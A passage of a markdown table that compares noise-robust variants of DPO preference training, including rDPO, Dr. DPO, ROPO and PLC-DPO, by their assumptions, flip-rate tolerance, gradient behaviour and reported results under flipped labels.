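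| rDPO | Flip rate | 0.90 | Larger than DPO's | Often better than DPO, by widely varying amounts |
| Noisy likelihood (UDPO) | Flip rate | 0.90 | Fades to zero | Ahead of rDPO in most of its own paper's tests |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | That the model is mostly right | Certainty for the majority | Fades to zero | Strong under random flips, worse than DPO when flips follow length |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | That the majority is right | Certainty for the majority | Fades to zero | Best in its own paper, and useful for filtering data |
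| ROPO, α = 6 | Share of pairs to drop | 0.93 for the loss alone | Falls to about half its maximum | Small losses at 40% flips in its own paper, mixed results elsewhere |
| RE-PO | A starting reliability, ideally with annotator identities | 0.90 if the estimated reliability is right | Fades to zero | Gains in its own paper, none on average in a later test |
| PLC-DPO | That low margins signal errors | No fixed value | Can reverse direction | Best average over 57 combinations, but misjudges hard pairs |
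| CompassDPO | Limits on softening and capping | No fixed value | Shrinks and can reverse slightly | Best in its own safety tests |
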